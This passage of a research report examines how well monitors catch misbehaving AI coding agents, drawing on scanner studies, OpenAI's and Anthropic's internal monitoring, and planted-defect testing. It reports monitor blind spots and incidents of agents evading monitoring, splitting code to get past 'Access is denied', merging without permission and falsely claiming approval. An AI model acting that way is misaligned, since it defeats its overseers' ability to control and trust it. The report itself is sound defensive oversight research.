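| Access to answers (62) | GPT-5.4 | 53% | 70% (58–84%) | 7% | 16% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 42% (33–53%) | 5% | 5% |
| Guessable answers (19) | GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93% (80–100%) | 56% | 14% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 44% (29–64%) | 49% | 6% |
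| Unclear answer format (20) | GPT-5.4 | 22% | 25% (13–51%) | 5% | 3% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 45% (27–70%) | 29% | 11% |
| Tool failure (10) | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 74% (42–100%) | 26% | 11% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 17% (0–46%) | 10% | 8% |

Sonnet 4.6 had a lower catch-rate in the test than in development for all four flaws, while GPT-5.4 had a higher one for three. The only drop clearly too large to be due to chance was Sonnet 4.6's fall from 98% to 44% on guessable answers. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 49% to 6%, as would happen if its threshold had been raised. For each flaw, the model with the higher catch-rate in development also had the higher one in the test. This mildly supports the claim that rankings carry over, since it would happen by chance one time in 16.

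The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts when they graded the test transcripts, but not when they graded the development ones. This may have brought the test labels closer to the scanners' verdicts and made the test rates look better.

Mohl and colleagues give no catch-rate for each benchmark, which rules out the most useful comparison, between the two familiar benchmarks and the three new ones. They plot only the share of transcripts that the scanners flagged and the share where reviewers confirmed a flaw. Wherever reviewers confirmed a type of flaw, the scanners also flagged it at elevated rates. In several benchmarks, however, the scanners flagged a large share of transcripts in which reviewers found few or no flaws. Separate catch-rates would mean little anyway, because ten tool failures across five benchmarks average only two each.

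### How many transcripts a test needs

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts different questions require. The simplest question is whether bad cases are rare, given that a monitor found none. If a share p of transcripts is bad and the monitor's catch-rate is c, the chance of finding nothing in n random transcripts is:

(1 − p × c)^n

If a monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts, about 75 transcripts in a row without a confirmed alarm are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that 5% or more of all transcripts are bad. At a catch-rate of 50%, it takes about 120. The calculation assumes that a person checks every alarm, so false alarms don't count.

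How much a clean result rules out depends on the monitor's catch-rate in the environment being checked. Suppose a company assumes a catch-rate of 50% because a vendor measured that elsewhere, and the monitor finds nothing in 120 transcripts. If the true catch-rate is 17%, like that of Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures, the result rules out only shares of bad transcripts above about 15%.

Measuring the catch-rate itself takes far more work. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed bad cases, which give a margin of error of roughly 8.5 points when the true rate is 85%. If 10% of transcripts are bad, a reviewer must read about 1,000 to find 100 bad ones. In the payment system described earlier, where 20 of 10,000 changes were bad, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 changes. Even with their enriched sample, Mohl and colleagues confirmed at most 62 cases of any one flaw.

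Comparing a monitor's catch-rate between two codebases requires many bad cases in each. Even with 100 bad cases per codebase and catch-rates of 85% and 70%, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 11 points.

### False alarms from not knowing local norms

Some of the scanners' false alarms came from rules that a transcript doesn't explain. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and it omits the Python packages that the research code needs because installing them is part of the task. The GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the resulting difficulties as tool failures. Sonnet 4.6 had the same instructions but recognised that the difficulties were intended.

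On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for improper access to answers. Agents there must break into a website and find protected information, so the task requires them to search where they would normally not be allowed.

A different misunderstanding occurred in Tau2, where agents talk to a simulated customer. When the customer mentioned an order number, GPT-5.4 treated it as a leaked answer. Sonnet 4.6 mostly interpreted the conversation correctly. The development transcripts had included no such conversations, so the team could not have noticed the problem before freezing the instructions.

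A company could have equivalents of all three, such as a build system that starts without its dependencies, a team that attacks the company's own software, and an agent that takes instructions through a chat. A monitor without information about these norms could flag most of the harmless work. If the company then raises the threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable, the monitor will miss more real faults, which lowers its catch-rate.

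It is sometimes unclear what a monitor should flag. In Ghosh's test, Sonnet 5.5 flagged five runs that Ghosh counts as honest because the agents passed unaltered tasks. In two of them, the agent tried to install a common software package in an environment without network access. In the other three, the agent fitted code to an original LiveCodeBench test that contradicted its own task. Another owner might want alarms for all five.

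*ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch and used a panel of nine AI judges to assess whether agents with internet access had cheated. The judges disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on the agent. It was often unclear whether reading a package's documentation or source code should count as cheating. Random variation in a judge's answers probably explains only part of such disagreement, since three runs of the same model agreed on 90% of transcripts on average in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). The monitor has no single catch-rate to measure until the owners decide what counts as a violation.

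Where an environment's rules are settled, the obvious remedy is to include them in the monitor's instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives each monitor a paragraph on how the environment checks an agent's work, and sets a separate threshold for each environment. In its coding environment, four monitors caught 67% to 87% of cheats, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 11%. Because these monitors were fitted to that environment, a company that copied the instructions without rewriting the paragraph and resetting the threshold would have no reason to expect the same rates.

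### From synthetic transcripts to more realistic ones

Real sabotage by AI agents is rare, so developers often tune monitors on transcripts written by language models. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors tuned this way also work on agents that use real tools. They wrote or generated 15 sets of monitor instructions and tried each with three models on two collections of 1,000 synthetic transcripts. The final test used 7,500 transcripts of agents working with real tools in five settings. In half of these, the agent had secretly completed a harmful task the researchers gave it.

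The score is the average catch-rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Random guessing would score 10%. The monitors that did best on the two synthetic collections scored 85% and 87% in the realistic test. A monitor tuned on 1,000 of the realistic transcripts scored 81%, although the search for that monitor was less thorough. There was therefore no sign that synthetic data was the limiting factor.

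The ranking of the instructions mostly held in the realistic test too. For one synthetic collection, the worst, median and best instructions stayed in that order. For the other, the best did slightly worse than the median, but the difference was within the margin of error.

A further experiment compares the score before and after the move. Storf and colleagues trained an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the synthetic transcripts. It scored about 90% on synthetic transcripts that they had kept out of training and 91% on the realistic ones, after they removed the longest. But the 91% hides large differences between the five settings:

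| Setting | Score of the trained monitor |
|---|---|
| BashBench (command-line work) | 99% |
| AgentDojo (office and banking tools) | 99% |
| Infrastructure-as-Code (cloud configuration) | 94% |
| SHADE Arena (long tasks with email and documents) | 83% |
| RogueEval (code that runs or evaluates AI models) | 74% |

A prediction interval for a sixth setting would be wide, because there are only five settings and they differ so much. The best tuning method also depended on the setting. Among four tuned versions of Kimi, one with automatically optimised instructions did best on SHADE Arena and worst on RogueEval, while one with hand-refined instructions did the reverse. These two versions differed by 9 points in one setting and 13 in the other, although Storf and colleagues consider all four essentially tied.

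The catch-rates apply only to runs in which the agent completed the harmful task. Storf and colleagues excluded the 49% of runs in which an agent received such a task but did not complete it, because they couldn't tell failed attempts from refusals. A company would also want to catch failed attempts, but the test did not measure how often the monitors would do so.

### Whether familiar public code inflates the results

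Most of these tests use public code, which the monitor's language model has probably read in training. This could help the monitor notice when a change departs from the real project. Language models can recall such details. In one CVE-Bench transcript that Mohl and colleagues describe, an agent forged a login using the secret key of D-Tale, a public data tool, without looking the key up. The agent just noted that the key was known. But this example involves an agent rather than a monitor, so it doesn't show that recall raises a monitor's catch-rate.

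The evidence from bug finders and code reviewers is suggestive but indirect. Familiarity with the code may have helped the general models that Nie and colleagues tested on Nginx, and may explain part of the drop that Yang and colleagues found in proprietary repositories, but neither study isolated its effect.

In *ImpossibleBench*, the monitors missed 35% to 58% of the cheats on SWE-bench, which draws on famous projects such as Django and Astropy. Any benefit from familiarity with these projects was too small to offset the other difficulties. If familiarity did help, the catch-rate would be lower on similar private code.

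None of these studies ran the same monitor on matched public and private code. Such a test would plant the same kinds of faults in a well-known project and in a private one with the same language, similar change sizes and similar documentation. Instead of the private project, testers could use a public one that began after the model's training ended. The model would have no memory of it, and testers wouldn't need access to a company's code. With 100 faults in each project, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so a test that small could detect only a large effect of familiarity.

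## Evidence from an organisation's own alerts and planted defects

A company that runs a monitor on its private code can test it there, without a matched public project. AI developers have the most experience of this because their staff use coding agents heavily. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies known to have published information about such monitoring. Both companies monitor their agents offline, so the monitor reads a session after the agent has acted.

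### OpenAI's alerts over five months

OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the main figures. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviews each session, including the agent's written reasoning, commands and their output, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigns a category and a severity to behaviour that seems to conflict with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

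In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers had staged the misbehaviour. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, went unmonitored. But 0.1% of 30 million sessions would be 30,000, so the gap could matter if agents misbehave more often in those set-ups.

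The claim closest to a catch-rate is that the monitor flagged every session employees had reported separately, plus others nobody had reported. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 60 of 248 bad sessions are blatant, and the monitor catches all 60 plus 90 of the 188 subtle ones. If employees report only blatant cases, the monitor will have flagged every session they reported, although its catch-rate is about 60%.

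OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many bad cases the monitor misses in open-ended real work. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real use in several ways.

### Anthropic's figures for each stage

Anthropic described its monitoring in more detail in its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. Another also reads the prompts, which normally contain the history of the session. For the most common agent set-ups, this second monitor reads a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the agent takes an action, plus everything the first monitor flags.

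Sampling 25% of exchanges can cover much more than 25% of actions, because each later exchange includes the earlier ones. If nine more exchanges follow a bad action, and Anthropic samples each exchange independently, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of reading at least one of the ten that include the action. If the bad action comes in the last exchange, the chance is only 25% unless the first monitor flags it.

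The table shows how often the second monitor raised an alarm in various tests, using the version in service when Anthropic wrote the report.

| Test cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Harmful side tasks in SHADE-Arena, with the agent reasoning at length | 97% |
| Successful harmful side tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench (69) | 93% |
| Hard cases from MonitorBench (20, each run three times) | 87% |
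| The same hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk (7) | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy that a human tester found | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

None of these figures is the catch-rate for Anthropic's internal use, because nobody knows which test cases real misbehaviour would resemble. The 0% came from a tester at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview would reliably find and exploit such weaknesses, and its best guess is that the catch-rate is high for most kinds of misbehaviour. That conclusion depends on a judgement about the mix of cases as well as on the measurements. Testers must choose their attacks before they have seen any real ones from the agent, a problem that *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026)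 examines using a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production.

Researchers do not read every session that raises an alarm. A later stage discards 95% of the second monitor's alarms, and a summarising tool helps researchers choose about 50 sessions a week to read. To test the later stage, Anthropic placed five transcripts from a staged attack in a day of real traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 28% to 99%. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the later stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

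The catch-rate that matters to a company is the share of bad cases that a person eventually recognises, which is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose the monitor reads 90% of bad cases and flags 90% of those, the filter passes on 80% of the flagged ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see. The company then catches 58% of bad cases, although its monitor has a measured catch-rate of 90%. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often the monitor flags planted transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a person. The test with five transcripts partly answers this criticism, but it is very small.

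The later stages have become more important as the number of alarms has grown. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, so automated filters decide the outcome of nearly every alarm.

Coverage can also fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor's skill. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.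 This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending routine offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents on frontier models, so the coverage described in the Mythos Preview report is out of date.

### OpenAI's code reviewer in tests and in use

OpenAI also has an automated code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes before they join the main codebase. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they tested it and what happened in use.

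In one test, people graded the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines and a little context, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. A catch-rate measured with full access therefore shouldn't be applied at a company that shows the reviewer only the changed lines, even if the code is similar.

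Within OpenAI, the reviewer reads every proposed change. It comments on 36% of those written entirely by the company's coding agent, Codex, and authors change their code in response to 46% of these comments. For comments on changes written by people, the figure is 53%. The 46% and 53% are rough indicators of precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one. They don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

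Trębacz and colleagues measured a catch-rate on OpenAI's own code, but only for known problems. They took comments that an earlier reviewer model had made and people had confirmed, then checked how many of the same problems the new reviewer found. The test therefore excluded any problems that the earlier model missed. For example, if a codebase has 100 bugs and the earlier model found 60, a new model that finds 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40 would score 90% on this test, but its true catch-rate would be 64%. The test is likely to overestimate the catch-rate when the two models are related, because they will tend to miss the same bugs.

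The same bias affects comparisons between versions of the reviewer. A version with more time to think may find problems that its predecessor missed, but the test can't count them as catches. Trębacz and colleagues point out that somebody would have to check these findings by hand.

OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive and that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. The drop in later fixes is more relevant because it concerns faults that got past the reviewer. But it could have other causes, such as better coding agents, and it doesn't measure the catch-rate.

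### What the unflagged changes add

Most organisations check only the cases that their monitor flags, so they can measure its precision but not its catch-rate. Calculating a catch-rate from such cases is an error that medical researchers call verification bias. If only patients who test positive have a definitive examination, the test seems to miss hardly anyone.

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 changes and flags 200. Reviewers check all 200 and find that 150 are bad, so precision is 75%. They then check a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged changes and find five bad ones.

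| | Changes | Checked | Bad among those checked | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 500 | 5 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 155 | 248 |

The monitor missed 5 defects in the 500 unflagged changes that reviewers checked, or 1%, which suggests it missed about 98 in all 9,800. It caught 150, so its estimated catch-rate is 150 out of 248, or about 60%. A company that pooled only the cases it had checked would calculate 150 out of 155, or 97%, which is too high because the reviewers checked every flagged change but only about one in 20 of the others.

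The 60% estimate is uncertain because it depends on just five cases. The 95% interval for the share of bad changes among the unflagged ones is about 0.3% to 2.3%, which gives a catch-rate between 40% and 82%. If the reviewers checked 2,000 unflagged changes and found 20 bad ones, the estimate would still be 60%, but its interval would narrow to about 50–71%. In their scanner study, Mohl and colleagues made better use of reviewers by oversampling suspicious transcripts and then weighting the results.

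Reviewers' mistakes on unflagged changes affect the measured catch-rate much more than their mistakes on flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless changes bad, about half of the five unflagged changes they called bad are harmless, and the catch-rate is closer to 75%. If they overlook half of the bad changes in the sample, the monitor actually missed about 196, and the catch-rate is 43%. Reviewers may well overlook bad changes, because the faults that escape a monitor are often hard for people to see too.

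Even a large random sample of the sessions that OpenAI's internal monitor didn't flag might contain no bad ones. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's figures that the monitor escalated only 0.001% to 0.01% of sessions. If it missed twice as many bad sessions as it escalated, a reviewer would have to read between 5,000 and 50,000 unflagged sessions to expect to find one. When bad sessions are this rare, random checks can show that the monitor isn't missing many, but they can't establish what share it misses.

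### Planted defects as a local test

Planting defects avoids this problem because the testers decide how many bad cases there are. The result applies to the target codebase and the version of the monitor in use there, without any assumption about how well another codebase represents it.

If the true catch-rate is c and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is c^n. The 95% lower bound is the catch-rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

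lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults planted | Lower bound if the monitor catches all | Lower bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

To be confident that its monitor's catch-rate is at least 90%, a company therefore needs the monitor to catch all of about 30 faults. Anthropic's second scan found all four known break-ins, which by the same formula implies a catch-rate of at least 47%. Even that figure is too high, because the four break-ins were not independent. They all happened in tests that the same outside partner built, under the same misconfiguration.

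Planted defects may not be independent either. If testers copy one fault into 30 places, a monitor that recognises it once will probably recognise it every time, so the test is closer to one observation than to 30. Different faults in different modules, written by several people, provide much more information.

The bound also applies only to faults like the ones planted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring of training runs reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn credit without doing the task properly. This figure doesn't cover hacks that nobody had thought of. If real faults come in two equally common kinds and the testers plant only one, the monitor might miss every fault of the other kind, so even if it catches all 59 planted faults, the lower bound on its overall catch-rate is only 47.5%.

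To measure the whole process, testers can send planted faults through the same filters and reviewers as real cases, without telling the reviewers which are which. They should also run the monitor on the original version of each change, since an alarm on both versions doesn't show that the monitor detected the fault. They need a reliable record of every planted fault so that none ends up in the finished product.

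### Whether artificial faults resemble real ones

Software engineers have used artificial faults for decades to evaluate test suites, the collections of automated tests that a project runs to find bugs. They create mutants, copies of a program with one small change each, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". A good test suite should fail on most mutants, but researchers have to test empirically whether a suite that does so will also find real bugs.

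Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. They started from 1,179 bug fixes and kept those where a test reproduced the fault and they could isolate the fix from unrelated changes. For each fault, they compared the project's tests before and after its developers added or improved a test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the improved tests should also detect more mutants.

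In a comparison using about 230,000 mutants, adding the new test led the suite to detect more mutants in 362 of 480 cases (75%). Some of this improvement came from running more code. The improved suite detected more mutants in 94% of cases where the new test reached code that the old tests had never run, and in 59% of cases where it didn't.

Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) had at least one mutant that the improved tests detected and the old ones did not. Another 32 would have needed stronger or additional kinds of mutant. For example, one fault was a missing call to a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Testers could plant such faults by deleting similar calls, but the standard mutants did not include these deletions. The remaining 63 faults (about 18%) had no obvious equivalent among simple changes to code.

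The share of faults without a matching mutant also varied between projects, from 17% in Commons Lang (11 of 65) to 36% in Commons Math (38 of 106). Much of this difference may be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that one standard set of artificial faults represents every codebase equally well.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites that detected more mutants tended to be better at finding real faults, and mutant detection was more strongly related to finding real faults than the share of code the tests ran was. But Just and colleagues did not treat the share of mutants a suite detected as an estimate of the share of real faults it would detect. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The evidence therefore supports using mutants to rank test suites more than it supports using them to measure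 a catch-rate.

Unlike test suites, code monitors usually read the code instead of running it. A mutant that changes the program's behaviour in the same way as a real bug might look much more or much less suspicious to a monitor than the bug does. Evidence that test suites respond similarly to mutants and real faults therefore doesn't show whether a language model does too.

A company can make its artificial faults more realistic by taking them from its own history. *The Care and Feeding of Wild-Caught Mutants* (Brown, Vaughn and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to base mutants on changes that programmers have made. An even simpler method, which Just and colleagues used to recreate real faults, is to take the corrected program and reverse the fix. Faults from a company's own records reflect its language, libraries and conventions, and a private fix is less likely than a public one to have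 been in the monitor's training data. However, the records contain only faults that were eventually found, and most will be honest mistakes.

A company has hardly any real examples of deliberate sabotage by agents to copy. Anthropic's monitor flagged 100% of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of the seven internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk. Seven cases are too few to establish a difference, and the two sets may contain different kinds of behaviour. Kezendirane's monitor also did worse on unscripted cheating than on scripted examples of the same tricks. A company therefore has some reason to treat its monitor's catch-rate on scripted sabotage as an upper estimate.

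### What changes between organisations

Two organisations with similar code can get different catch-rates from the same monitor if they use it differently, for example by setting different alarm thresholds. OpenAI gave up some catches to make its code reviewer more precise, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Its rule is that a comment is worth making when the expected benefit of a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

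Suppose checking one of the monitor's comments takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. If catching a bug saves 20 hours, as it might at a payment company, a comment is worth making when it is more than 7% likely to be correct. If catching a bug saves only one hour, as it might in a personal research notebook, the comment must be more than 75% likely to be correct. The payment company should therefore want many alarms that a research team would not. If the company relies on a test that used the research team's threshold, it will probably underestimate what the monitor can catch.

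The same rule can produce different settings within a company. OpenAI uses a separate, more sensitive checker while training its coding models, because missed errors matter more there and nobody has to read the false alarms. That checker may also receive extra information about the task. Its catch-rate would poorly predict the deployed reviewer's, even on identical code.

Limited review time can lower the catch-rate at any threshold. In the example with 10,000 changes, reviewers checked all 200 alarms and found 150 bad changes. If they had time to check only 100 of those alarms, chosen at random, they would find about 75 bad changes, or 30% of the estimated 248. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sessions a week, and OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week. A small company may have time to review only a few a week, but it will also have far fewer sessions.

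Organisations also disagree about which cases are bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. In some of these sessions, agents merged changes without permission or falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. Each rate is 200 to 2,000 times the share of sessions that OpenAI escalated. The users, agents and monitors differed too, but different definitions could easily account for much of the gap.

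A stricter definition can raise or lower the catch-rate. If an organisation counts only severe sabotage, careless mistakes no longer affect the rate, and these may be easier or harder to detect than sabotage. Anthropic's later stage did not surface the two mass deletions of computing jobs, which the company considers clear violations of the users' intent and would like to catch. The deletions would not count as misses under a definition limited to the most dangerous behaviour.

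Which agents a company uses affects both how many bad cases there are and how easy they are to spot. OpenAI's code reviewer found known problems more reliably in code written by people than in code written by Codex. At least with this reviewer, a company whose agents write most of its code should expect a lower catch-rate than one where people write most of it.

Even the wording of an agent's instructions can affect how often it tries to get around restrictions. One OpenAI agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several workarounds, including splitting up suspicious code so that no single step looked harmful. OpenAI found that the instructions it had given the agent encouraged this, and rewriting them made such incidents less frequent. Another company using the same model with the old wording would have more of these incidents.

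New tools can also change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic built a deliberately misaligned test model whose harmful behaviour did not appear in the kinds of work staff currently give agents. The company's monitoring detects the behaviour when it occurs, but the example shows why a long period without alerts gives limited reassurance about a company that uses different tools, or about the same company after it introduces a new one.

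OpenAI's monitor receives the agent's full written reasoning, but customers who pay for access to a model may have only a summary of its reasoning to give their monitor, or none. To learn what their monitor can catch, they would need to plant defects and test it with only the reasoning they receive.

Access to private code determines who can check the results. A vendor can count the comments that customers accept, but it can't count the faults its monitor missed without permission to inspect the unflagged changes. The customer has the code but may not know how the monitor works or have staff who can recognise subtle sabotage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests giving outside evaluators access to an AI company's internal monitoring. They could check whether some traffic is exempt, whether risky sessions go to weaker monitors, and whether agents can bypass monitoring.

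GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agent activity they monitor for each type of use, the share of planted attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends that they report the delay before detection and plant attacks that resemble plausible real ones. Separate figures for each stage would help other organisations more than a single overall catch-rate. A company with the same monitor but half the coverage could at least correct for the coverage, then plant its own defects to test the stages that depend on its code and reviewers.
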